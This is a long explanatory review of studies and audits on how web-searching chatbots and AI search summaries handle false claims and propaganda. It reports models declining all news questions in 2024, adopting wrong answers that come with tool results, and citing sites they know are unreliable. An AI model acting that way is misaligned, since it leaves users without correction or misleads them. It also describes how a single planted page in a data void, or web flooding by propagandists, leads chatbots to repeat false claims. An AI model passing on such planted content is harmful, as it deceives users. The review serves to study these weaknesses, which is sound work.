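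The loaded queries returned noticeably different summaries, especially for lesser-known parts of a theory. Most of these summaries rejected the theory, but often with little more than a statement that it was misinformation. In the 15-minute cities searches, 12.5% of the summaries presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. A query about cities and "control" returned a summary in which critics worried about a blurred line "between convenience and surveillance". Someone who typed that query out of suspicion could easily take this as confirmation.

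The chemtrails summaries rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory. Google demoted problematic results about chemtrails after researchers criticised it in 2015, and Kasianenko and colleagues conclude that the company could protect users from newer theories in the same way. They may be right, but the chemtrails theory has been around since the 1990s, so many more pages debunk it than debunk newer theories. The comparison can't separate the effect of Google's safeguards from the effect of having more good pages. A Google spokesperson told The Conversation, the site that first published the researchers' article, that AI Overviews, like ordinary search, try to match pages to "the words in your query", which is roughly the problem the researchers had described.

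The links below the summaries were not much safer, since the loaded searches also returned YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories. But a searcher can see that a result is a Facebook post before reading it, whereas a summary puts everything in the same neutral prose.

### Picking pages that are close but wrong

The six chatbots in the Stanford audit gave 1,497 wrong answers. In 38.8% of these, the chatbot had found no adequate page. In another 32.7%, it had found a page on the right subject with different details and answered from that. Together these make up over 70% of the errors, while only 3.3% came from misreading the right page.

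The second kind, which Suzgun and colleagues call "smart wrong", is harder for a user to notice. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language trade site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%. A user who followed the link would have found that figure there.

The chatbots answered 79.3% of Hindi questions correctly, compared with 88.9% to 91.3% for the other five groups, and every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, reports that even the five best chatbots were wrong on about 16% of Hindi questions, compared with 5% to 8% elsewhere. The models wrote fluent Hindi, so the researchers attribute the errors to the search. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi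 news outlet.

The gap may be somewhat smaller for people in India. The researchers sent every question from servers in the United States, which may have favoured English pages. The BBC's Hindi service also carries more local stories, which the chatbots handled less well in any language. Comparing stories on the same subject narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The audit also found that chatbots may be unable to use a reliable page even when one exists. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened AI companies with legal action. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did and GPT-5 almost never did. The chatbots that did not cite the BBC usually found the same facts elsewhere. But if only one careful outlet has examined a false story, a chatbot that cannot use that outlet may have no other reliable source, even though a person could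 open the article in a browser.

### Weighing pages that disagree

A chatbot has to weigh the pages it finds against one another, and it should count five copies of a story as little more than one. But *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a piece of information can overturn a model's preference for more credible sources. Instructions in the prompt did not reliably fix this, though additional training did. The researchers used invented material and made the models choose between fixed answers, so the effect may be weaker in real conversations.

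Models may also trust a claim more because it came from a search. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) kept the question and the wrong answer the same and varied only who supported the answer. Models adopted the wrong answer far more often when an apparently credible source backed it than when the user did, and were particularly likely to adopt it when it appeared as the official result of a lookup tool. A page that a chatbot finds by searching reaches the model in much the same form, so the model may initially trust it too much.

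A model can also have the information it needs to discount a site and still use it. Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media. The newsletter Marcus on AI reported that OpenAI's older model o3 described the network as unreliable when asked, yet cited it in its answers to two of seven test questions. Neither answer mentioned what Pravda was.

### Writing one answer

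Each step so far leaves signs that a person could see on a page of search results. The story may appear on only three odd sites, and if they all use the same headline, that suggests copying. If no familiar news outlet appears, that is a sign that nobody reliable has confirmed the story. A chatbot's written answer can leave out all of this, so a paragraph drawn from one anonymous page can look much like one drawn from ten good ones.

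The links under an answer only partly make up for this. Vykopal and colleagues found that GPT-4o took only about 2% of its citations from sites they rated unreliable. But it gave about 14 links per answer, and 14% of its answers included at least one disinformation site. A reader would have to check the whole list to find it. In research from Washington University in St. Louis, reported by NPR, the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews.

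Warnings can also come too late in an answer. NPR asked Meta AI about a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI credited the story to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that no official source had confirmed it. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but has limited use after so much repeated disinformation.

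### One planted page in each of 56 data voids

Most of these studies look at one or two steps, but Michele Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi tested the whole process in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They invented 56 harmless false claims in areas such as business, health and politics, checked that little or nothing about them existed online, and published one web page supporting each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro a neutral, an excited and a sceptical question about every claim, for a total of 504 answers. They took the pages down when the study ended.

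The planted content surfaced in 31% of the answers. In nearly all of those, the chatbot repeated the content with a link. Occasionally it used the content without credit or only listed the page as a source. Pages on the least visible sites never surfaced, and excluding them raises the figure to 42.3%. The 31% therefore depends on the mix of sites the researchers chose.

Claims attached to recent events surfaced most often, and questions that presupposed a conspiracy brought up planted content least often. The researchers think loaded questions may trigger the chatbots' safeguards, but did not test this. The choice of chatbot made no significant difference.

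Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used planted content included any warning or doubt about it. The next table combines the published counts for the three chatbots.

| Wording of the question | Planted content surfaced | Warned, when content was cited or used | All answers with planted content and no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31% | 16% | 25% |
| Excited | 34% | 25% | 24% |
| Sceptical | 28% | 41% | 15% |

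Sceptical wording hardly changed how often the planted content surfaced, and the small difference could be chance. It did make a warning more likely. Together, the two effects lowered the share of answers that passed on planted content without a warning from 25% to 15%. Still, warnings appeared 41% of the time, and a user who explicitly doubts a claim might expect them more often.

When the researchers added two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question, the share of answers containing the planted content rose from 31% to 39%. They did not report a significance test for this increase, but it matches what Aslett and colleagues saw with "engineered famine".

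The experiment can't show whether the answers would change a reader's mind, because nobody outside the team read them. The team also didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine. In a data void, the planted page might well have been the first link there too, but the searcher would have seen how little else there was. Every question already contained the invented term or claim, so the percentages apply to people who have come across the false story and gone to check it.

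### Deliberate seeding or a shortage of good pages

Researchers disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian propaganda. Some argue that propagandists flood the web with false stories so that AI models will absorb them, a tactic known as "LLM grooming". *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) makes this case on behalf of NewsGuard, the company behind the source-quality scores. In March 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by the Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of responses, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no answer in the rest, according to Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources*.

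Sadeghi quotes the propagandist John Mark Dougan telling a Moscow meeting in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi also describes a false story about a Danish F-16 instructor, "Jepp Hansen", supposedly killed in a Russian strike on Ukraine. Before the story appeared, searches for the name turned up little except an obscure 19th-century immigrant to America. Several chatbots later repeated the story as fact.

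Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, doubt that grooming is behind these answers. On one day in April 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, four times in each place, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Of those 34, 14 came from highly specific questions that NewsGuard had used, and 20 from similarly specific questions that matched Pravda stories. Broad claims that major outlets had debunked produced almost no Pravda citations. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when no reliable source has written about the subject.

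They also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its audit's full set of questions or coding rules, for choosing obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though they flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI companies data on false claims.

But the rival study used only three broad questions, and nearly all its Pravda citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot. The 34 answers that cited Pravda were also less careful than the low totals suggest. Four used the links to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about a third treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", and only one clearly labelled the site as a source of disinformation.

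Audits of propaganda in chatbot answers define it so differently that their percentages can't simply be compared. *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), by the Washington advocacy group FDD, found "state-aligned propaganda" in 57% of answers, but its count includes Al Jazeera and Turkey's Anadolu Agency. Maristany de las Casas counted only sources linked to the Russian state and found them in 18%, with two links to Pravda among 300 answers. According to FDD, its figure is high because large state outlets publish a great deal, reach readers worldwide and are easy to access, so AI systems pick them up easily.

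Much of the disagreement disappears when we distinguish two ways that propaganda can get into an answer. It could enter a model's training data and shape answers even when the chatbot does not search. This is grooming in the strong sense, and Alyukov and colleagues found little sign of it. Or the chatbot could find the propaganda during a search because nothing else has been published on the subject. Guerra and colleagues showed that propagandists can deliberately cause this with a single page that the search tool can find. Riddle, an outlet that covers Russia, also considers the two camps' views compatible, since propaganda does best on obscure subjects until they attract attention and rebuttals.

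If the shortage of good pages is what matters, Pravda's millions of articles may add little beyond more chances to fill a gap that nobody else has noticed. Repetition could still help the propagandists, since there is evidence that models give repeated information extra weight. According to NPR, a working paper by Wack found that AI tools make more false statements about subjects with many dubious sources and few good ones, which fits both explanations. Testing the two explanations separately would require holding the amount of reliable coverage fixed while varying the number of unreliable pages. Guerra and colleagues leave tests with several planted pages to future work.

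Blocking known propaganda sites is not enough to keep chatbots from repeating their stories. When NewsGuard repeated its audit in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated its stories from other unreliable sites. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, July 2026) reported that chatbots were still citing Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

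## AI answers and search results compared on the same false claims

Someone who doubts a story and doesn't ask a chatbot will probably use a search engine, which can also mislead. Finding out which is safer requires testing both on the same false claims, as NPR and NewsGuard did in mid-July 2026.

NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or groups aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a false-premise question ("why did this happen?"). For example, after Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv in June, pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine, so one false-premise question was why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots and Google's AI Overview rejected that premise.

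NewsGuard staff put the 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, all with web access. NPR collected the first page of results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex, along with the AI summaries from all but Yandex, which rarely produced one.

### How NPR scored the answers and the links

NPR compared each AI answer with NewsGuard's fact-check and asked three questions:

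1. Did the opening give an accurate yes or no, or challenge the false premise?
2. Did the answer accurately analyse the premise or the sourcing at any point?
3. Did it reach the correct conclusion?

NPR rated an answer with three yeses a debunk, one with three noes a complete failure, and anything in between muddled. It judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence.

NPR used a different rule for pages of links because they have no conclusion to grade. It counted a page as a failure only when all its relevant links repeated the false claim uncritically. A link was relevant if it addressed the claim, concerned the same people and events, or gave broader context. Links about a different event did not count as relevant.

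*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives the counts for chatbots and links. NPR found that summaries failed more often than links, and the table shows the smallest number for summaries consistent with that finding.

| Tool | Collected | Did not challenge the false claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 180 answers | 12 | 6.7% |
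| Search links | 120 first pages | 18 | 15% |
| AI summaries | 62 summaries | At least 10 | Above 15% |

Chatbots debunked the false narratives in about three-quarters of their answers, or roughly 135 of 180. Another 12 were complete failures, so about 33 must have been muddled. If we count those as failures too, the chatbots failed about 25% of the time, which is worse than the links. NPR's ranking of chatbots above search therefore depends on comparing only the worst outcomes. That is reasonable, since a search page with one sound link among nine false ones also passes.

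The summaries varied so widely between products that an average over the three is of little use to someone who uses only one. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked most of the narratives. Bing's appeared for fewer than half and mostly failed to debunk them. DuckDuckGo's fell between the two on both measures.

### How firm the ranking is

The 8-point gap between chatbots and links would have a margin of error of about 7 points if every answer and page were independent. The true margin is probably wider because the answers and pages all concern the same 15 stories. A story that no reliable outlet had covered could produce up to eight failed pages, one for each combination of engine and question, so as few as three stories could account for all 18 failed pages.

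The comparison also depends on which search engines are included. If Yandex produced 12 of the 18 failed pages, the other three engines failed on 6 of 90, or 6.7%, the same rate as the chatbots. The chatbots' lead over the links that most people in the United States would see may therefore be smaller than the overall figures suggest.

Still, there are good reasons to think chatbots have a real advantage. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled or state-aligned media about as often as search pages linked to them, so the chatbots probably did better because of how they handled the pages they found. ChatGPT's answer about how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president included a note that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts. Someone reading a list of links would have to work that out alone.

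Chatbots can also read pages in languages that the user can't. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that a chatbot had found and summarised the only debunking of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish. He now often starts with AI tools on subjects he doesn't know well, and he recommends asking the chatbot to look at the evidence again because the second answer is usually better. NPR's test did not include such follow-up questions.

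Bad sources still seem to make Claude's answers somewhat worse. State-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Claude failed to debunk a narrative than in answers where it succeeded. This is only a correlation, and a shortage of better pages could explain both the state-aligned sources and the failures.

The results apply only to questions in English. NewsGuard separately tested 11 chatbots on ten Chinese falsehoods. The chatbots repeated them 24% of the time in English and more often in Mandarin. NewsGuard attributes the higher rate in Mandarin to state-sponsored content on Mandarin-language websites.

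### Why links and answers don't fit on one scale

A search page gives readers several links to choose from, while a chatbot gives them a single answer. NPR's rule gives a page full credit for one good link, wherever it appears. Suppose two of ten links are good and a reader opens three at random. The chance of missing both good links is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47%, but the page still gets full credit. Real readers don't choose at random, because they can see the headlines and site names, but they also favour the top results, and the good links may be further down.

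The rule also lets a results page pass on a link that only gives background, such as an article about the monastery's history that never mentions who shelled the building. On the other hand, a page that fails may still make a careful reader wary if they notice that every site on it is unfamiliar, a clue that a single written answer can leave out.

A fairer comparison would measure what people conclude after using each tool. Without that, a test could score AI answers on their opening sentences and search results on the first two or three headlines and snippets, since a hurried reader sees those first. NPR already does this for AI answers with its first question.

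### The companies' objections

Google spokesperson Davis Thompson said the company's products had done well but disagreed with the method. He said many "failed" responses included useful context and links, and called the queries "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. DuckDuckGo made a similar criticism.

The point about context is weaker than it seems because NPR counted an answer as a complete failure only if it contained no accurate analysis of the premise or sourcing. Helpful remarks about the claim itself could therefore appear only in muddled answers, which NPR left out of the comparison with links. The point about links is stronger because a results page passes if one of its links is sound, while a summary with false text gets no credit for a sound link beside it. Whether it should get credit depends on how often people open those links.

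The test measures how often the tools fail someone checking a new false story. Such a search is nearly always unusual, and data voids occur in unusual searches. Google is probably right that few people ask these questions, and the test doesn't show that 15% of all searches mislead. But according to NewsGuard, all 15 narratives had spread on both websites and social media, so people had some reason to look them up.

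Microsoft said that its AI answers are based on search results and that it encourages users to check the sources. The failed queries that NPR sent to Microsoft no longer produce a summary. Google said it had updated some responses. Anyone who repeats the test with the same questions will therefore get a better result than users got in July, but these repairs don't show that the products will do better on the next false story.

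### Full Fact's questions before a fact-check exists

Some of NPR's narratives were up to seven months old, which gave reporters time to examine them. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began a harder test in February 2026. Just before publishing an article on a claim, its reporters asked ChatGPT, Grok and three versions of Gemini a neutral question about the claim, then asked again afterwards.

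Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries from before publication and 6 from after, and a single entry can cover several models that got the same claim wrong. Of the 33 earlier entries, 27 concerned pictures or video. For example, most of the models accepted an AI-generated picture of a broken cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real, and Grok and ChatGPT said that footage of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv.

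These numbers can't be turned into a failure rate, because Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked. They also aren't directly comparable with NPR's, because asking where a video was filmed differs from asking about an event. To locate a video, a model may need to identify an image that no web page describes yet.

The second round of questions gives some evidence that fact-checks help. Every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture answered correctly after the article appeared, and Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected other errors. But two Gemini models still identified an AI-generated image of Earth from the Artemis II moon mission as real. Grok no longer misquoted New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but wrongly stated that he was not the mayor. Some of the improvement might have happened without Full Fact, since other outlets were covering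 the same stories and a model can answer differently when asked twice.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact had tested its API, which other software uses to connect to a model, instead of the ChatGPT that consumers use. It also said that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the image or video files affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them.

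OpenAI's objections are a good reason not to treat the 39 errors as a measure of the consumer apps. Google's retest is weaker evidence because the company ran it after Full Fact contacted it. By then, fact-checks were online for the claims Full Fact had already written about, and the original test was meant to capture the period before they existed. One of the three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was also from Google's newest generation at the time. A better test would put the same questions to the consumer apps on the same day, with the total number of questions published.

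### NewsGuard's regular monitor

NewsGuard has tested chatbots on false claims since 2024, at first monthly and now quarterly. It says it gives each model 30 prompts based on ten false claims. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, the prompts are neutral, leading (they assume the claim is true) or malicious (they try to get round the model's safeguards).

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Inflection's chatbot had the highest rate, at 57%, followed by Perplexity at 47%. Gemini's rate rose from 7% to 17%.

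The doubling is less striking next to the results for other months. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. The figure then rose by 15 points between July and August 2025, almost as much as the 17-point rise over the whole year. Each edition uses ten claims, and some sets are probably harder than others, so two months can't establish a trend.

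Part of the rise in repeated falsehoods may reflect fewer refusals rather than a decline in chatbots' ability to identify false claims. In 2024 many chatbots declined to answer questions about the news, but by August 2025 they answered every prompt. Refusing had kept them from repeating falsehoods, but also from correcting them.

The January 2026 edition of NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* reported a false-claim rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots. In May, NewsGuard tested the same 11 on ten claims and released the results in a report available on request through a form.

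That 28% is about four times the share of chatbot answers that failed completely in NPR's test, though NewsGuard worked on both. The monitor includes five chatbots that NPR left out, including Inflection's and Perplexity's. If its mix of prompts hasn't changed, a third are malicious, while NPR's test had none. If the monitor's ordinary prompts failed 7% of the time, as in NPR's test, the malicious ones would have to fail 70% of the time to average 28%. If muddled answers count as failures, NPR's rate is about 25%, and the malicious prompts would need to fail only 34% of the time. Different definitions of failure could therefore explain much of the gap.

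The relevant results for someone checking a claim in good faith are those for neutral and leading prompts, which the overall rate hides. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the findings. It offers reliability ratings, data on false claims, and tests that look for weaknesses in AI developers' models, which it says reduce failures by two-thirds or more. High failure rates help to sell those tests, which is a reason to want the full prompts and answers published, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. In the July 2026 test, NPR reviewed the answers itself but relied on NewsGuard's fact-checks and choice of narratives.

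### Whether the cited pages support the answer

A reader can catch a wrong answer by opening its sources, as long as the sources contain what the answer attributes to them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a Washington University study, found that the cited pages don't support about one in nine claims in AI Overviews. The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model to break the overviews into single factual claims and compare each with the text of the cited pages. The model's verdicts matched human judgement in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

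Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages conflicted with one another on 1.4%. The overviews averaged about 1.4 unsupported claims each, though 42% had none.

The one-in-nine rate of unsupported claims is closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. The researchers did not read cited social media pages. If those pages supported every claim counted as unsupported in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Claims about weather forecasts and school closures also inflated the rate, because the cited pages had often changed by the time the software read them.

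The audit tested whether the overview matched its sources, and those sources can be wrong. An overview that repeated a propaganda site's story and linked to the site would get a perfect score. A true statement with a missing link would lower the score. About half of the searches concerned sports, and few of those users would have been checking a doubtful claim.

In the audit, trending searches that began with "why" produced an AI overview 73% of the time, compared with 40% for those that began with "did". A person who asks why an event happened, and so assumes that it did, may therefore be more likely to see an overview than one who asks whether it happened. However, the searches covered different subjects, so wording may not fully explain the difference.

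Xu and colleagues also compared the credibility of the sites cited in the overviews with that of the ordinary results, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overviews' sources averaged 0.73, and the full first page of results averaged 0.62. But the top three links averaged 0.75, slightly above the overviews' 0.74 for the same searches. Someone who usually opens the first few results wouldn't get more credible sources by reading the overview instead.

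Cited pages can support AI answers much less well when the questions are longer. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions, averaging 44 words, to Google in September 2026. They estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues found support for about 95% of health claims, but from only 74 overviews about health.

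The questions and methods differ. The software that Agnoli and colleagues used agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements and was usually too strict when it disagreed. They corrected for this, but a correction based on 100 statements leaves much uncertainty. Neither figure should be treated as the general rate for AI Overviews.

Agnoli and colleagues also graded the answers against criteria written by physicians and found that accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the statements. If this holds for news, a reader who opens the links and finds that they support the summary still has to check whether the sources are right.

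### How often people open the sources

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured what people do when an AI overview appears. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans used a browser extension for two weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to see Google as usual, see it without the overviews, or use AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. When the extension removed an overview, the ordinary results moved up, and few people noticed the change.

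Overviews came up in about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw them made 0.38 clicks to outside websites on average, including clicks on the overview's own links, compared with 0.61 for people whose overviews the extension had hidden. People who saw the overview opened no outside page in 72% of searches, compared with 54% for the others. The difference arose almost entirely when the overview was at the top of the page, where it appeared more than 80% of the time.

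If people behave this way when they check claims, Google's argument that a failed answer may still provide useful links is hard to defend. About 72 of every 100 people who saw a misleading summary would leave without opening any page that might correct it. NPR's generous rule for links has the same problem, since more than half of searches without an overview also ended with no outside click. Those readers saw only headlines and snippets, so an accurate article in the results might not have helped them.

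People checking a doubtful claim may well click more than people looking up a recipe or a film's release date. Agarwal and Sen did not report verification searches separately from other kinds, so the 72% is a rough guide. The experiment is much better evidence that overviews reduce clicking, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random and found no difference between the groups on searches that would not have produced an overview anyway.

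People in AI Mode opened no outside page in 70% of all their searches, compared with 60% for people who used Google as usual. The comparison is only suggestive, because many people in the AI Mode group dropped out or got around the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually comfortable with AI answers.

Removing the overviews did not change how people rated the quality of the information they found or how easy it was to find. People who read fewer sources were just as satisfied as people who read more, so satisfaction is a poor measure of whether a tool gave them a well-checked answer.

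## What people believe after checking a claim with AI

NPR, Full Fact and NewsGuard graded AI tools' answers but did not measure what readers believed afterwards. A reader may ignore a correct answer or misread a cautious one. A reader may also follow a wrong answer, which researchers call over-reliance.

A short formula connects the two kinds of accuracy. Let *a* be the share of claims on which the tool is right, *r* the share of people who judge correctly when the tool is right, and *w* the share who judge correctly when it is wrong. Then:

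share of correct judgements = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Grading the tool's answers measures only *a*, how often the tool is right. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time, and 85% of its users judge a claim correctly when it is right but only 30% do when it is wrong. Users will then judge correctly 79.5% of the time. A tool that is right only 80% of the time does about as well (80%) if 85% of its users still judge correctly when it is right and 60% do when it is wrong.

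### Catching false headlines without helping readers

An early experiment found a wide gap between ChatGPT 3.5's accuracy and its usefulness. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) tested 2,159 Americans on the same 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some saw ChatGPT's assessment under every headline, some could click to reveal it, some saw fact-checks written by people, and a comparison group saw only the headlines. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. ChatGPT 3.5 could not search the web.

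ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers about the other two. It labeled only three of the 20 true headlines true and four false, and gave uncertain answers about the other 13.

Participants who saw every AI assessment were no better than the comparison group at telling true claims from false ones. Their discernment was 4.5 points lower, with a margin of error that just includes zero (−10.0 to 0.9). Discernment was 0.3 points lower among participants who could choose whether to see the assessments. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points.

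Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Averaged over 20 true and 20 false headlines, these changes account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts on false headlines did little to help participants. The human fact-checks barely changed belief in false headlines either, and 15.6 points of their gain came from greater belief in true ones. Most participants probably doubted the false headlines already and needed help with true headlines that sounded unlikely. ChatGPT would have scored 90% on a test that counted only how many false headlines it caught, but that score would not have shown how little its verdicts helped.

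Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's assessments, those who opened one were about 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false. DeVerna and colleagues point out that people chose for themselves whether to look, so the assessments may not have caused the difference. People may have been more inclined to open them for headlines they already found plausible.

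### An AI explanation or the pages behind it

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared showing people an AI's explanation of a claim with showing them the passages the explanation was based on. Online workers had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to fool other people. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group saw only the claims, another also saw the ten Wikipedia passages that a search tool ranked most relevant, and a third saw the claims with a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

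| What people saw | Correct, all claims | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Time per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Ten passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 minutes |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 minute |

People were almost equally accurate overall with the passages and with ChatGPT's explanation, and the explanation took less than half the time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so they do not seem to have noticed a difference.

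ChatGPT was right about 78% of these claims. The formula and the table's figures show that its explanation beats the passages only if ChatGPT is right more than about 70% of the time. Below that rate, it misleads more people than it helps. The threshold would change with another tool, because people may adjust their trust as they discover how often it fails.

Each group had only 16 people, who judged 20 claims each, so the 35% comes from roughly 70 judgements. The passages were also better than those a reader of a new false story is likely to find, since 93% of the sets included at least one sentence needed to settle the claim. In a data void, people reading the passages might have done no better than people reading a wrong explanation.

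*CANDY* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an explanation that would be hard to doubt. Asked about a rumour that a butcher in China's Jilin province had killed 12 people over a land dispute, a language model replied that it was not a rumour and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government. The police had found that no such case existed. Invented facts were the most common flaw in the explanations examined. Even so, in the paper's human study, people with different levels of education checked Chinese claims faster and more accurately with a model's help than without it.

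### Chatbots against search on well-covered topics

The UK government's AI Security Institute has run the largest comparison of chatbots with ordinary search. For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues first surveyed 2,499 British adults just after the July 2024 general election. They estimate that up to 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

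They then ran trials with 2,858 other people, of whom 1,147 took part in the comparison with search. They randomly assigned 584 to a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and 563 to a search engine. Each person looked into two of four topics: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Everyone rated true and false statements about all four topics on a seven-point scale before and after. Ratings on the two topics a person had not looked into show how answers change when people simply rate the statements twice, a check that the before-and-after experiments in *Nature* lacked.

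In both groups, research raised agreement with true statements and lowered agreement with false ones. With chatbots, agreement rose by 0.13 points for true statements and fell by 0.18 for false ones. With search, it rose by 0.08 and fell by 0.10. The researchers' statistical model, which also takes the topics people did not research into account, puts the difference between chatbots and search at 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. (These figures are in the model's own units, not points on the seven-point scale.)

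Luettgau and colleagues conclude that the two methods work equally well, but their trial cannot distinguish a negligible difference from a small real one in either direction. They decided in advance that any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 would be negligible, and they support their conclusion by noting that their interval contains this whole range. Showing equivalence usually requires the interval to lie entirely inside the negligible range, and theirs extends past it on both sides.

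The range of possible differences is fairly wide compared with the benefit of doing the research at all, which was 0.26 on the same scale. The interval allows a difference of up to a third of that benefit in favour of search, or up to half of it in favour of chatbots. Because intervals narrow with the square root of the sample size, a trial would need about 5,500 people to show equivalence by this standard even if the true difference were zero, and about 15,000 if the estimate stayed at 0.02.

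The trial is still good evidence against a large difference on topics like these. One false statement was that the prison population had tripled in ten years to more than 100,000, and another was that there is documented evidence that 5G networks spread COVID-19. Government statistics or years of news coverage can settle such claims, much as official figures settled the welfare claim in the Japanese experiments. The trial also did not use the newer chatbots that search the web, so it shows little about how well chatbots would handle a story published that morning.

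A few of the labels are also questionable. The researchers labeled false the statement that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, although some scientists did claim this. Labels like that add noise to both groups' results and make a real difference harder to detect.

Chatbot users finished their research in 17.9 minutes on average, compared with 19.8 for search users. This difference is much smaller than in the Wikipedia experiment, where people read one paragraph instead of ten passages. Here people talked with a chatbot or ran their own searches, with no time limit.

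### People follow the verdict even when it is wrong

More recent models with live search get far more headlines right than ChatGPT 3.5 did. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, gave 705 Americans a chatbot built on GPT 5.1 that searched the web during the conversation. Each person rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, all at most six months old, on a five-point scale, discussed each with the chatbot, and then rated it again.

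The researchers built one version of the chatbot that drew on left-leaning outlets such as the Guardian and HuffPost, and another that drew on right-leaning ones such as Fox News and Breitbart. They told each version to reflect the matching political outlook. In the first study, 412 people used both versions, and in the second, 293 people chose one. Depending on the version and study, the chatbot correctly labelled 85% to 91% of false headlines and 80% to 91% of true ones.

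| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When the chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called one true. When the chatbot called a false headline true, trust rose by only a third to just over half as much as it fell when the chatbot correctly called one false.

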